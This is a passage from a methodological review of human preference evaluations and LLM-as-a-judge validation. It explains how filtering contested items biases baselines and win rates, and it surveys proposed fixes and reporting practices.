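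The matched comparison is slightly uneven because the judge is compared with the median of all the raters, while the held-out human is compared with the median of one fewer. With three raters, that leaves the median of only two scores, which is hardly more stable than one person's score. He and colleagues say the method needs at least four raters to work properly.

The next table gives the results for four of the rating criteria. Content adequacy is how well a summary covers what the code does, with separate figures for Java and Python. "What" and "why" are how well a commit message describes a change and explains the reason for it. An item is contested if all three raters of a code summary gave different scores, or if the six scores for a commit message spanned at least two points.

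| Criterion and items | Raw gap | Matched gap | Pairwise gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content adequacy, all | +0.23, +0.06 | +0.26, +0.12 | +0.25, +0.12 |
| Content adequacy, contested | −0.42, −0.43 | −0.43, −0.43 | −0.27, −0.28 |
| Commit "what", all | +0.16 | +0.24 | +0.17 |
| Commit "what", contested | +0.09 | +0.20 | +0.04 |
| Commit "why", all | −0.05 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| Commit "why", contested | −0.24 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
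| Readability, all | −0.05 | +0.12 | +0.07 |

By the raw gap, the judges were better than the humans at rating the readability and the "why" of commit messages. By the matched and pairwise gaps, the humans were better at both, and they were ahead across all nine combinations of criterion and programming language, although the difference for readability could be due to chance.

On contested "why" items, GPT-4's agreement with the human median was 0.63, compared with 0.40 among individual humans. But a held-out human's agreement with the median of the other five was 0.57. Using that as the baseline removes about three-quarters of GPT-4's apparent lead, and the remaining difference of 0.06 was not statistically significant.

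### Why a fair baseline is not enough on contested items

For content adequacy, the matched baseline makes no difference on contested items, and GPT-4-turbo still seems far better than the humans. The researchers chose these items because the human scores differed, which forces human agreement down. They didn't use the judge's scores, so the selection doesn't force its agreement down in the same way. If two raters give a summary a 2 and a 4, a third who gives it a 3 is closer to each of them than they are to each other. The third rater would seem to have better judgement, but the advantage comes from how the researchers chose the item.

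He and colleagues tested this by giving a human the judge's role. They held out one rater, called an item contested if the other two disagreed, and measured the held-out rater's apparent lead over those two. They repeated this for each of the three raters and averaged the results, then put GPT-4-turbo in the same role.

| Matched gap on contested content adequacy items | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
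| GPT-4-turbo, main analysis | −0.43 | −0.43 |
| Held-out human in the judge's role | −0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4-turbo, same items and raters as the held-out human | −0.26 | −0.30 |

The human had about the same "superhuman" lead as the judge did in the main analysis. In the last two rows, which give the fairest comparison, the judge's lead is smaller than the human's. The result therefore gives no reason to think that GPT-4-turbo is better than a person at judging disputed summaries.

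The pairwise gap treats the judge as an ordinary rater, but it still favours the judge by 0.27 and 0.28 on these items, because the same human scores determine both which items count as contested and how well the humans agree.

In the split-panel control, three of the six raters decide which items are contested, and the other three provide the human baseline and the judge's target. He and colleagues repeated this for all 20 ways of choosing the first three. On contested "why" items, GPT-4's lead was only 0.03. In another check, five raters chose the items, and the sixth rater and GPT-4 were each scored against the five raters' median. This time the human led by 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to +0.12. These results are consistent with no difference between GPT-4 and a typical rater on disputed messages.

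### What scores on agreed items mean

Analysing only unanimous items favours the humans instead, because their baseline is then exactly 1 and a judge can at best match it. On unanimous content adequacy items, GPT-4-turbo scored 0.63 in Java and 0.68 in Python, so it appears to fall short of the humans by 0.37 and 0.32.

He and colleagues measured part of this bias on the commit messages by using five raters to decide which items were unanimous and scoring the sixth rater on those items. Human agreement fell from 1 to 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why". GPT-4 was still significantly worse than the held-out human, but by less than before. On readability, the same method cut Mistral Large's shortfall on high-agreement items from 0.27 to 0.13, which was no longer significant.

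Filtering can lower a judge's chance-corrected score. GPT-4's alpha on "why" was 0.75 over all messages but 0.58 on the unanimous ones. For the newer Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 0.60 to −0.03. He and colleagues attribute the low values to skewed scores, since human ratings of the unanimous messages varied little and left few differences for alpha to measure. Reporting only the filtered alpha could make a fairly good judge look useless.

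The study also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and two systems that combine several automated ratings. Each newer judge agreed with the median human score more closely than the original judge in at most four of nine comparisons. This suggests that replacing the model won't reliably close the gap by itself. It doesn't establish that more capable models are no better at judging, because the study reused the original studies' prompts. The paper also proposes a single score that gives contested items less weight.

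### Grouping items by other people's votes

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) judged language models more favourably in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. Three doctoral students and 13 models classified 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies by answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text was about taxes.

In the seven studies with the higher human agreement, alpha between humans averaged 0.61, and all but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. Nakamura and colleagues compared the models with individual people, and majority labels would probably have been easier to match. An increase of only 0.08, for example, would put a model that scored 0.55 ahead of the humans. Even without that advantage, most models agreed with humans about as well as humans agreed with each other. The three students were the paper's authors and had no training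 or practice round, so the result doesn't show that the models match trained coders.

The researchers held out one student and classed a text as clear if the other two agreed, and ambiguous if they didn't. In the seven studies with higher human agreement, the models matched the held-out student an average of about 89% of the time on clear texts and 66% on ambiguous ones. In the other seven, the averages were about 81% and 65%.

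This is better than selecting texts by the same vote that later serves as the answer, but it still gives no usable human baseline for the ambiguous texts. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, a third must agree with exactly one of them, so the human figure is always 50%. The models' 65% or 66% is higher, but that isn't evidence that they handle ambiguous texts better than people.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 human ratings and preferences for answers to open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", with 25 people judging each example. Automated judges and reward models matched human ratings less well when people's preferences differed, even though the answers were of similar overall quality.

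This finding is consistent with the apparent success of judges on contested items in Elangovan's study. A judge can match people less well on contested items than on clear ones and still appear to beat the human baseline, because the baseline falls even further.

A weaker match on contested items is also partly unavoidable. With 25 votes and an even split, the observed vote share has a standard error of 10 percentage points. If the true preference probabilities in a contested subset have a standard deviation of only 5 points, a judge that predicted them exactly would have a correlation of about 0.45 with the observed vote shares. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation would be about 0.89. Jiang and colleagues' result is a good reason to test judges on matters of taste, but a lower correlation there doesn't by itself show that a judge predicts people's preferences poorly.

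### How forced choices can favour a worse judge

A majority filter can only remove disagreement that appears in the votes. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines cases where a rater would accept more than one answer but has to choose one. Two such raters may vote differently. They may also vote the same way out of habit, which makes the item look clear even though both would have accepted either answer.

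Suppose a study has 100 items. On 60 of them, people find only one output acceptable. On the other 40, they find both acceptable but pick the longer one because they have to choose. One judge picks the acceptable output on 50 of the first 60 items and the longer output on the other 40, so it agrees with the humans on 90 items. A second judge picks the acceptable output on all of the first 60 but the shorter output on the other 40, so it agrees on only 60. Researchers who select the judge with the higher agreement would choose the one that picks an unacceptable output ten times over the one that never does. Keeping only the unanimous items wouldn't help, because the human votes are unanimous on all 100.

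Guerdan and colleagues instead recommend asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. They compared this with forced choice on 11 rating tasks, including summary fluency and factual consistency, using nine commercial language models as judges. They selected judges by their agreement with the human answers, then checked how well those judges performed a practical task, such as estimating how many outputs had a certain fault. Judges selected with standard forced-choice methods performed up to 31% worse than those selected with the new method.

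The 31% figure depends on assumptions about the human raters. The existing data recorded only one answer per person, so the researchers simulated which other answers people would have accepted. They tried a range of values based on how the models behaved when allowed to give several answers. In the fluency task, the chance that a model would also accept the positive answer after choosing the negative one ranged from 0.10 to 0.53. If people rarely accept a second answer, the new method adds less.

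Among the methods that use only forced-choice data, the best compared the full distribution of human answers with the judge's distribution, which preserves the margin of each vote. Guerdan and colleagues studied ratings and classifications, but they also recommend a clearly defined tie option for pairwise comparisons.

### Putting the judge in a rater's place

Researchers can also test whether a judge could replace one of the human raters. The Alternative Annotator Test (2025), as described in *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), holds out each rater in turn and checks whether the judge agrees with the remaining raters about as well as the held-out person does. The judge is allowed to do slightly worse because automated labels are cheaper. The test requires the same people to rate every item, which often isn't practical.

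*ALTRA-TEST* removes this requirement. It draws items at random with replacement, takes several human votes for each and replaces one of them with the judge's vote. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha for the human panel with alpha for the mixed panel, and repeats the process many times. By default, the mixed panel may show up to 10% more disagreement than the human one, where disagreement is 1 − alpha. If the humans have an alpha of 0.40, alpha may fall by up to 10% of 0.60, or 0.06. The judge passes if the fall stays within the limit in at least 95% of the repetitions.

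A judge can pass while being noticeably worse than the average rater. In a panel of two humans and a judge, two of the three pairs include the judge, so the panel's alpha falls by about two-thirds of the gap between judge-human alpha and human-human alpha. If researchers calibrate the limit for panels of three, a loss of 0.06 in the panel's alpha corresponds to an average alpha of about 0.31 between the judge and one human, compared with 0.40 between two humans.

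Omar and colleagues tested 18 language models on 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, 71 of the 201 combinations of model and data set (35%) passed. With each model's best prompt out of five, 95 (47%) passed, though some of this increase may come from giving each model five chances. They found that about 100 items are often enough for the test. They recommend using it only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that there is little shared opinion for the judge to preserve.

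This test doesn't work on items filtered for unanimity, because even a perfect judge would fail it. Human alpha would be 1 and the permitted loss would be zero. A judge that matched every label would only tie with the humans, but the rule requires an adjusted difference above zero. Milder filters also reduce the permitted loss, because they artificially raise human agreement.

Even on unfiltered data, the test measures whether a judge preserves the opinion that raters share. In the earlier example, where eight of ten raters prefer short answers, a judge that always picks the short answer would pass and make the panel look more reliable. Omar and colleagues therefore suggest testing each group of raters separately when researchers want the judge to represent all the raters. The choice of group can matter, since the three judges in Jha's study agreed more with crowd workers than with experts.

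## Deciding whether to leave out contested items, and what to report

Researchers can justify leaving out contested items if a faulty item or a factual mistake caused the disagreement, or if they only want to know about clear cases and label the result that way. They can't justify it when estimating how often people prefer one system to another, because that estimate should include the preferences of people who disagreed.

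### When leaving items out is justified

Filtering is easiest to justify when a task has a right answer, because when raters disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Even then, it is a crude remedy. People make more mistakes on hard questions, so removing contested items makes the test easier.

Researchers can keep a contested item by having experts decide the answer. In EDOS, a collection of 20,000 social media posts, three annotators labelled each post for sexism and experts decided the final label. *RA-DPO* (Wang, Raeissi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the annotators split on 22% of the posts and that the final label differed from the annotators' majority on 4.7%.

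The other good reason to leave out an item is that it is faulty. If a display error cut off one of the outputs, the votes don't measure what the researchers wanted. They should check every item for the fault, because if they inspect only the contested ones, unanimous items with the same fault stay in the study.

Researchers can sometimes repair a faulty item instead of dropping it. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether chatbot responses to medical questions met particular criteria. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference (odds ratio 1.01). Adding the missing context should therefore reduce disagreement, but only modestly, because this factor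 explained about 3% of the variance.

Some researchers filter out contested items to get a more reliable training signal. *RubricsTree* (2026) trains a health assistant on HealthBench Consensus, a subset that keeps only criteria on which a panel of physicians strongly agreed, such as when to refer someone to emergency care. This is safer than keeping only the responses on which raters agreed, because the physicians' approval of a criterion doesn't depend on which system later meets it.

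People can agree on a criterion and still disagree on whether a response meets it. Borgohain and Mariathas found 22.5% disagreement in judgements on the same consensus criteria that *RubricsTree* describes as unambiguous.

HealthBench's subsets have names, so readers can tell when a score covers only part of the benchmark. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes two of them, Consensus with 3,671 examples and Hard with 1,000, and tests its medical assistant only on Hard.

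### Should capability tests avoid divisive prompts?

Zhang and colleagues argue that general capability tests should use only items on which people largely agree. Developers often choose one policy for divisive requests, such as refusing whenever some users would want a refusal, or asking for clarification when a request is ambiguous. An automated judge that picks a winner on these requests favours one reasonable policy over another.

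Zhang and colleagues found that, on MultiPref, the judge picked a winner in 73.8% of comparisons where raters diverged, about as often as where agreement was high (73.1%). When raters diverged and only one response complied with the request, that response won 68% of the time and lost 18%. They give no comparable figure for the human raters, so the judge may partly have followed the preference of most raters.

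They then looked for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which an automated judge scores responses to real users' requests. They had trained a model on HelpSteer2 to predict the distribution of people's scores for a response, from 1 to 5. For each response, they multiplied the predicted probabilities of a 1 and a 5, which gives a high result only if both scores are likely. They averaged this product over the responses of five leading language models and read the 50 prompts with the highest averages, the top 5% of the benchmark.

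In 21 of these 50 prompts (42%), one response complied and the other refused, and the judge preferred the complying response every time. Another eight prompts (16%) were underspecified. In six of those, one of the models asked the user for clarification, and its response lost five times.

This check supports the complaint about the judge more strongly than the proposal to remove the prompts. A model chose the 50 WildBench prompts without any human votes on them, so people may not disagree about all of them. The model is also weak at detecting disagreement. Given one HelpSteer2 item on which raters strongly diverged and one on which they didn't, it rates the first as more divisive about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The check also gives no results for less divisive prompts, where the judge might favour complying just as consistently.

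Without these prompts, a system that refuses every borderline request and one that grants them all could get the same score. People choosing a system for a school or a clinic need to know about that difference. The 21 prompts are about 2% of WildBench, so they can change an overall win rate by about two percentage points at most, but they could determine a separate score for refusals.

Keeping the prompts and reporting them separately would be better. The developer can state a policy, such as asking for clarification when a request has several plausible meanings, and human raters can check how often each system follows it. The general score can exclude these prompts if its name makes that clear.

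### Counted votes and independent information

A filter for contested items can use the preference votes or information collected separately. Separate information avoids the bias from using the same votes both to choose the items and to measure the preference, but the filter can still change the mix of items.

*RA-DPO* shows how much the source of the information can matter. Wang and colleagues trained language models to label posts as sexist or not, and let them decline to answer on the posts with the lowest reliability scores. In one data set, EXIST, six people labelled each post, and the majority label counted as correct. A version of GPT-4o trained with this method was right on 82.8% of all posts. The table shows its accuracy on the half of posts with the highest reliability scores.

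| Information used to choose the posts | Accuracy on the chosen half |
|---|---|
| Model's confidence and word-level uncertainty | 85.3% |
| The same, plus agreement predicted from the text | 88.7% |
| The same, plus the six people's actual agreement | 96.2% |

In the last row, the same six votes help choose the posts and supply the right answers. This probably explains part of the jump from 88.7% to 96.2%. Real votes are also much better than a prediction at identifying hard posts, since predicted and actual agreement correlated at only 0.35.

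On EDOS, where experts decided the final label, predicted agreement did at least as well as actual agreement for most versions of the models. This would be expected if reusing the votes had inflated the EXIST result. However, EDOS has only three annotators per post, so actual agreement can take only two values, and the researchers used smaller models on it.

Filtering the training data for agreement brought no benefit. With 554 training examples, a small Llama model had an F1 score (averaged over the two labels) of 0.512 after training on unanimous posts and 0.543 after training on a random sample. The scores for a small Qwen model were 0.528 and 0.533, respectively. Selected and random samples also gave similar results at larger sizes. Training GPT-4o only on posts that split people three to three reduced its score from 0.724 to 0.653, but those posts have no majority label to learn from.

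Researchers can also use independent information to correct a label instead of dropping the item. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used two reward models to check preference pairs and reversed some of the labels. People agreed with the final label on 86% of the pairs whose labels were unchanged and 92% of those whose labels were reversed.

### What PADMÉ shows

Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, tested an independent filter against human votes. They wanted pairs of customer-service conversations with known winners to test automated judges with. They instructed an AI agent to handle the same task at two levels of quality, for example warmly and coldly, and labelled the conversation with the better instructions as the winner. The agent didn't always follow its instructions well enough for the difference to show.

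Two language models then compared the conversations without seeing the label. If either preferred the conversation that was meant to be worse, the researchers discarded the pair. To check the labels, six people in two panels of three judged 150 pairs from before the filtering.

| Pairs | Number | Label matches human majority | Alpha between humans | Average human confidence, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
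| All | 150 | 73.3% | 0.350 | 1.49 |
| Kept by the first model | 114 | 84.2% | 0.369 | 1.49 |
| Kept by both models | 104 | 84.6% | 0.383 | 1.51 |
| Removed by the first model | 36 | 38.9% | not given | 1.49 |
| Removed by the second model | 10 | 80.0% | not given | 1.30 |

The rise from 73.3% to 84.6% is good evidence that the filter removed wrong labels, because the human votes were not used to choose the pairs. If the researchers had kept only pairs whose label matched the human majority, accuracy would have been 100% by definition, so it would not have been evidence that the filter worked.

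The 84.6% figure may understate how good the labels are, because at this level of human agreement, even labels that were always correct about which conversation was more popular would match a panel of three at most about 90% of the time.

Alpha and confidence hardly changed after filtering, so the remaining pairs were about as contested as the full set. The result therefore doesn't support dropping contested items. It also doesn't show how an independent filter would affect a win rate, because the study compared labels with votes rather than one system with another.

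The filter also discarded good data, since 22 of the 46 pairs it removed had correct labels. The second model removed ten pairs, eight of them correctly labelled, and raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

The filter also changed the mix of pairs. It kept 84% of the pairs about friendliness but only 52% of those about clarity, where the labels were less accurate before filtering. This had little effect on the main result, since accuracy after filtering would be 83.8% instead of 84.6% if the three criteria had equal weight. But anyone who uses the data to test judges should check each criterion separately, because the remaining clarity pairs may be unusually clear examples.

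### A procedure for deciding

Researchers should begin by writing down what they want to estimate, because this usually settles what to do with contested items.

| Question | Contested items | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| How often do people prefer A? | Keep | Vote share |
| On how many items do most raters choose A? | Keep | Majority win rate, with the panel size |
| Which system gives more correct answers? | Keep, and have experts settle the answer | Accuracy |
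| Which system wins when the difference is clear? | Leave out, using separate raters to choose | Vote share on the chosen items, labelled as a subset |
| Can a judge recognise clear differences? | Leave out, using separate raters to choose | Match rates for the judge and a held-out human |

If the research question calls for a subset of items, the researchers should set the rule for choosing it before they see any votes. The rule has to state the number of raters, the agreement threshold and how to treat ties, because changing the threshold or the number of raters alone can change the winner. It should also list the faults that disqualify an item and name someone who doesn't know the votes to check for them. Researchers who already have the votes can instead report the results under every reasonable threshold, along with the result for all items.

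If a study leaves out contested items, one group of raters should choose the items and another should supply the ratings used for the result. With six raters per item, three can do each job, as in the split-panel control that He and colleagues used for automated judges. With fewer raters, researchers can hold out one rater at a time and use the others to choose the items. Neither method restores the prompts that the filter removed.

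For that reason, researchers should also report A's vote share among both the kept and the dropped items, and show which kinds of prompts the filter removed. In HealthBench, physicians split on 30.0% of the cases about seeking context, 25.8% of those about emergency referrals and 19.2% of those about expressing uncertainty. A unanimity filter would drop these split cases. The overall mix would change only moderately, but the filter would remove the largest share from the cases about seeking context, where a chatbot should have asked for more information.

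A reader can still check a paper that reports only the filtered result, provided it gives the share of items kept. With three raters and a forced choice, every item that a unanimity filter removes has one or two votes for A. If the filter keeps a share s of the items and A wins a share w of those, then A's vote share over all items lies between

s × w + (1 − s)/3 and s × w + 2(1 − s)/3

If a paper keeps half of its items and reports a filtered win rate of 70%, A's overall vote share is between 52% and 68%. A is ahead in this sample, though its lead could be very small. If the filtered win rate were 60%, the range would be 47% to 63%, and B might be ahead.

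### Ways to use the contested items

For most preference studies, the vote share with a confidence interval is the best main result. It counts every vote, and contested items pull it towards 50%, as they should when people are divided. The interval has to allow for repeated votes on the same item and by the same rater.

Researchers who want to show where the lead comes from can also report results by level of agreement. He et al. recommend giving the size of each group and the agreement between humans within it, and checking whether other cut-offs change the results. Again, the raters used to sort items into groups should be separate from those whose preferences are reported.

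Model developers can train on the full distribution of votes instead of the majority label. Zhang and colleagues built a reward model that predicts the mean and variance of each response's score. It uses these to calculate how likely a rater is to call two responses tied, or one of them slightly or significantly better. Training brings these probabilities closer to the actual votes.

On MultiPref, this model predicted individual preferences as well as a standard reward model trained on majority labels (66.4% against 66.3%). It was better at telling divisive items from agreed ones, scoring 0.615 against 0.458, where 0.5 is chance. Keeping the disagreement therefore did not reduce accuracy, although 0.615 is too low to identify divisive items reliably.

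A statistical model of raters and items can also use every vote. Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a mixed model to the physicians' yes-or-no judgements. Differences in the physicians' strictness explained 2.4% of the variance, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Removing the votes of seven unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

The remaining 81.8%, which the paper attributes to individual cases, includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between responses that they agreed on, because the model has no term for the case. Two physicians disagreed about 22% of the time, which implies that disagreement accounts for an average variance of 0.11 within a case, or about 61% of the total variance of 0.18. A model for a preference study should include a term for each item as well as each rater, so that it can separate disagreement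 from real differences between responses.

For tasks with a right answer, researchers can also weight raters by their estimated reliability, as in *STABLEVAL*.

### Weighting items by agreement

He et al. propose testing automated judges with Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA), a compromise that gives more weight to items on which people agree. They object to using only the high-agreement items because the cut-off is arbitrary and the sample can become tiny. For one of their criteria, how well a commit message describes a change, only 8.5% of the items would remain.

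The calculation uses three average distances for each item i:

- H_i is the distance between the scores of two different human raters.
- J_i is the distance between the judge's score and a human's.
- R_i is the distance between a random score and a human's. The random scorer ignores the item but uses each score as often as the humans do overall.

The weight of an item is the amount by which humans are closer to each other than a random score is to them, or zero if they are not closer:

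weight_i = max(0, R_i − H_i)

HCA then compares the judge's improvement over random scores with the humans' improvement:

HCA = sum of weight_i × (R_i − J_i) / sum of weight_i × (R_i − H_i)

A judge gets 0 if it is no closer to the humans than random scores are, and 1 if it is as close to the humans as they are to each other.

He et al. give an example with three items, each scored from 1 to 5 by three people. The random scorer uses all five scores equally often, and the judge gives the first two items a 4.

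| Human scores | H_i | R_i | Weight | J_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 | not needed |

HCA = (2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1) / (2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67) = 0.60

The judge improves on random scores by 60% as much as the humans do. The third item has no effect because people's scores for it disagreed more than random scores would.

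On rating scales with larger panels, HCA keeps most of the data. When raters scored how well commit messages explain the reason for a change, the most contested half of the items received 17% of the weight. Across the study, between 4% and 34% of items received no weight.

In a forced choice between two outputs, however, HCA can have the same effect as the filter it was meant to replace. If two different votes have a distance of 1 and both labels are equally common, R_i is 0.5 on every item. With three raters, a 2–1 split then gives an H_i of 0.67 and therefore no weight, so only unanimous items count. With five raters, a 3–2 item has no weight, and a 4–1 item has one fifth of the weight of a unanimous one.

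A score of 1 is also an unfair target, because the humans' votes determine both the weights and the human reference. To reach it, a rater or judge would have to agree with the panel as closely as the panel agrees with itself on the items where it happened to agree. In the earlier example, where 90% of people prefer one output on half of the items and 55% do on the rest, a new human rater would get an HCA of 0.60, and a judge that always picked the more popular output would get 0.81.

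HCA is therefore more useful for comparing judges on the same data than for deciding whether a judge matches people. He et al. recommend reporting it with results broken down by level of agreement, a confidence interval and a measure of how far apart the random and human references are. On code readability, the two references were so close that several judges scored above 1, which He et al. don't treat as evidence that those judges were better than people.

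### What to report

Many papers leave out information that readers need to judge a human evaluation. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers on language models that write long texts and checked each for 20 details of its human evaluation. The median paper included seven. Although 77% gave the number of annotators, only 46% reported agreement and 9% reported statistical measures such as confidence. About 30% explained how they resolved disagreements, most often by majority vote.

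Only 6% of the papers described filtering steps such as attention checks, and 22% described a procedure for ensuring the quality of annotations. In some papers, that procedure was to keep only the samples with full agreement. This filtering changes the result of a preference study, so papers should report it next to the win rate as well as in the description of quality control.

Mei and colleagues describe their own annotation in a paragraph that is a good model for other papers, but its figures don't match those in their methods section. The paragraph reports 73% agreement and a kappa of 0.54 on yes-or-no questions, while the methods section reports 81% and 0.51. Calculating every published figure with one script would help prevent such mistakes.

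The following checklist covers the details that matter most for contested items.

| Report | Reason |
|---|---|
| The systems, the source of the prompts and the number of items | Agreement is lower when systems are similar, as Hwang and colleagues found |
| Raters per item, total raters, votes per rater and how the researchers recruited them | Readers can judge the interval and whom the result describes |
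| The choices offered, the treatment of ties and how the order was shuffled | These affect both the win rate and agreement |
| The vote share, with an interval and the method behind it | This is the result for all items |
| The majority win rate, if used, labelled as such | It depends on the panel size |
| Raw agreement, kappa and how the votes were coded | The same votes can give different kappas |
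| The number of items with each possible vote count | Readers can recalculate most of the other figures |
| Every exclusion, with its reason, its timing and the number for each system | Exclusions can favour one system |
| For any subset, the share kept, who chose it, and results for kept and dropped items | Readers can see what the filter changed |
| For a judge, the score of a held-out human on the same items | Agreement within the panel is not a fair baseline |
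| The individual votes, with anonymous item and rater IDs | Others can test different rules |

The most useful addition to a report is the number of items with each vote count, which takes one line. A reader can calculate the vote share, the majority win rate, the filtered win rate, raw agreement and kappa from those counts alone.

The paragraph below uses invented numbers to show how a results section could cover these points briefly. A paper that kept only the 114 unanimous items could have reported a win rate of 73.7% from the same votes.

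> We compared systems A and B on 400 prompts from users. Before voting began, we removed 12 of the original 412 because a display error had cut off an output (7 from A and 5 from B). We recruited 100 raters online, and each cast 20 votes, giving five votes per item. They had no tie option, and we shuffled the order of the outputs for each rater. A received 60.4% of the 2,000 votes (95% confidence interval 57.1% to 63.7%, allowing for repeated votes on items and by raters, with an estimated rater correlation of 0.02). It won 64.0% of the items by majority. Raw agreement was 64.1%, and Fleiss' kappa, with votes coded by system, was 0.25. The numbers of items with 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 votes for A were 84, 92, 80, 66, 48 and 30. In a secondary analysis planned before data collection, we held out each rater in turn. The held-out rater chose A 65.9% of the time when the other four agreed (710 votes)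 and 57.4% of the time when they did not (1,290 votes). Creative writing made up 25% of all items but only 16% of the unanimous ones. We have published every vote with anonymous item and rater IDs.
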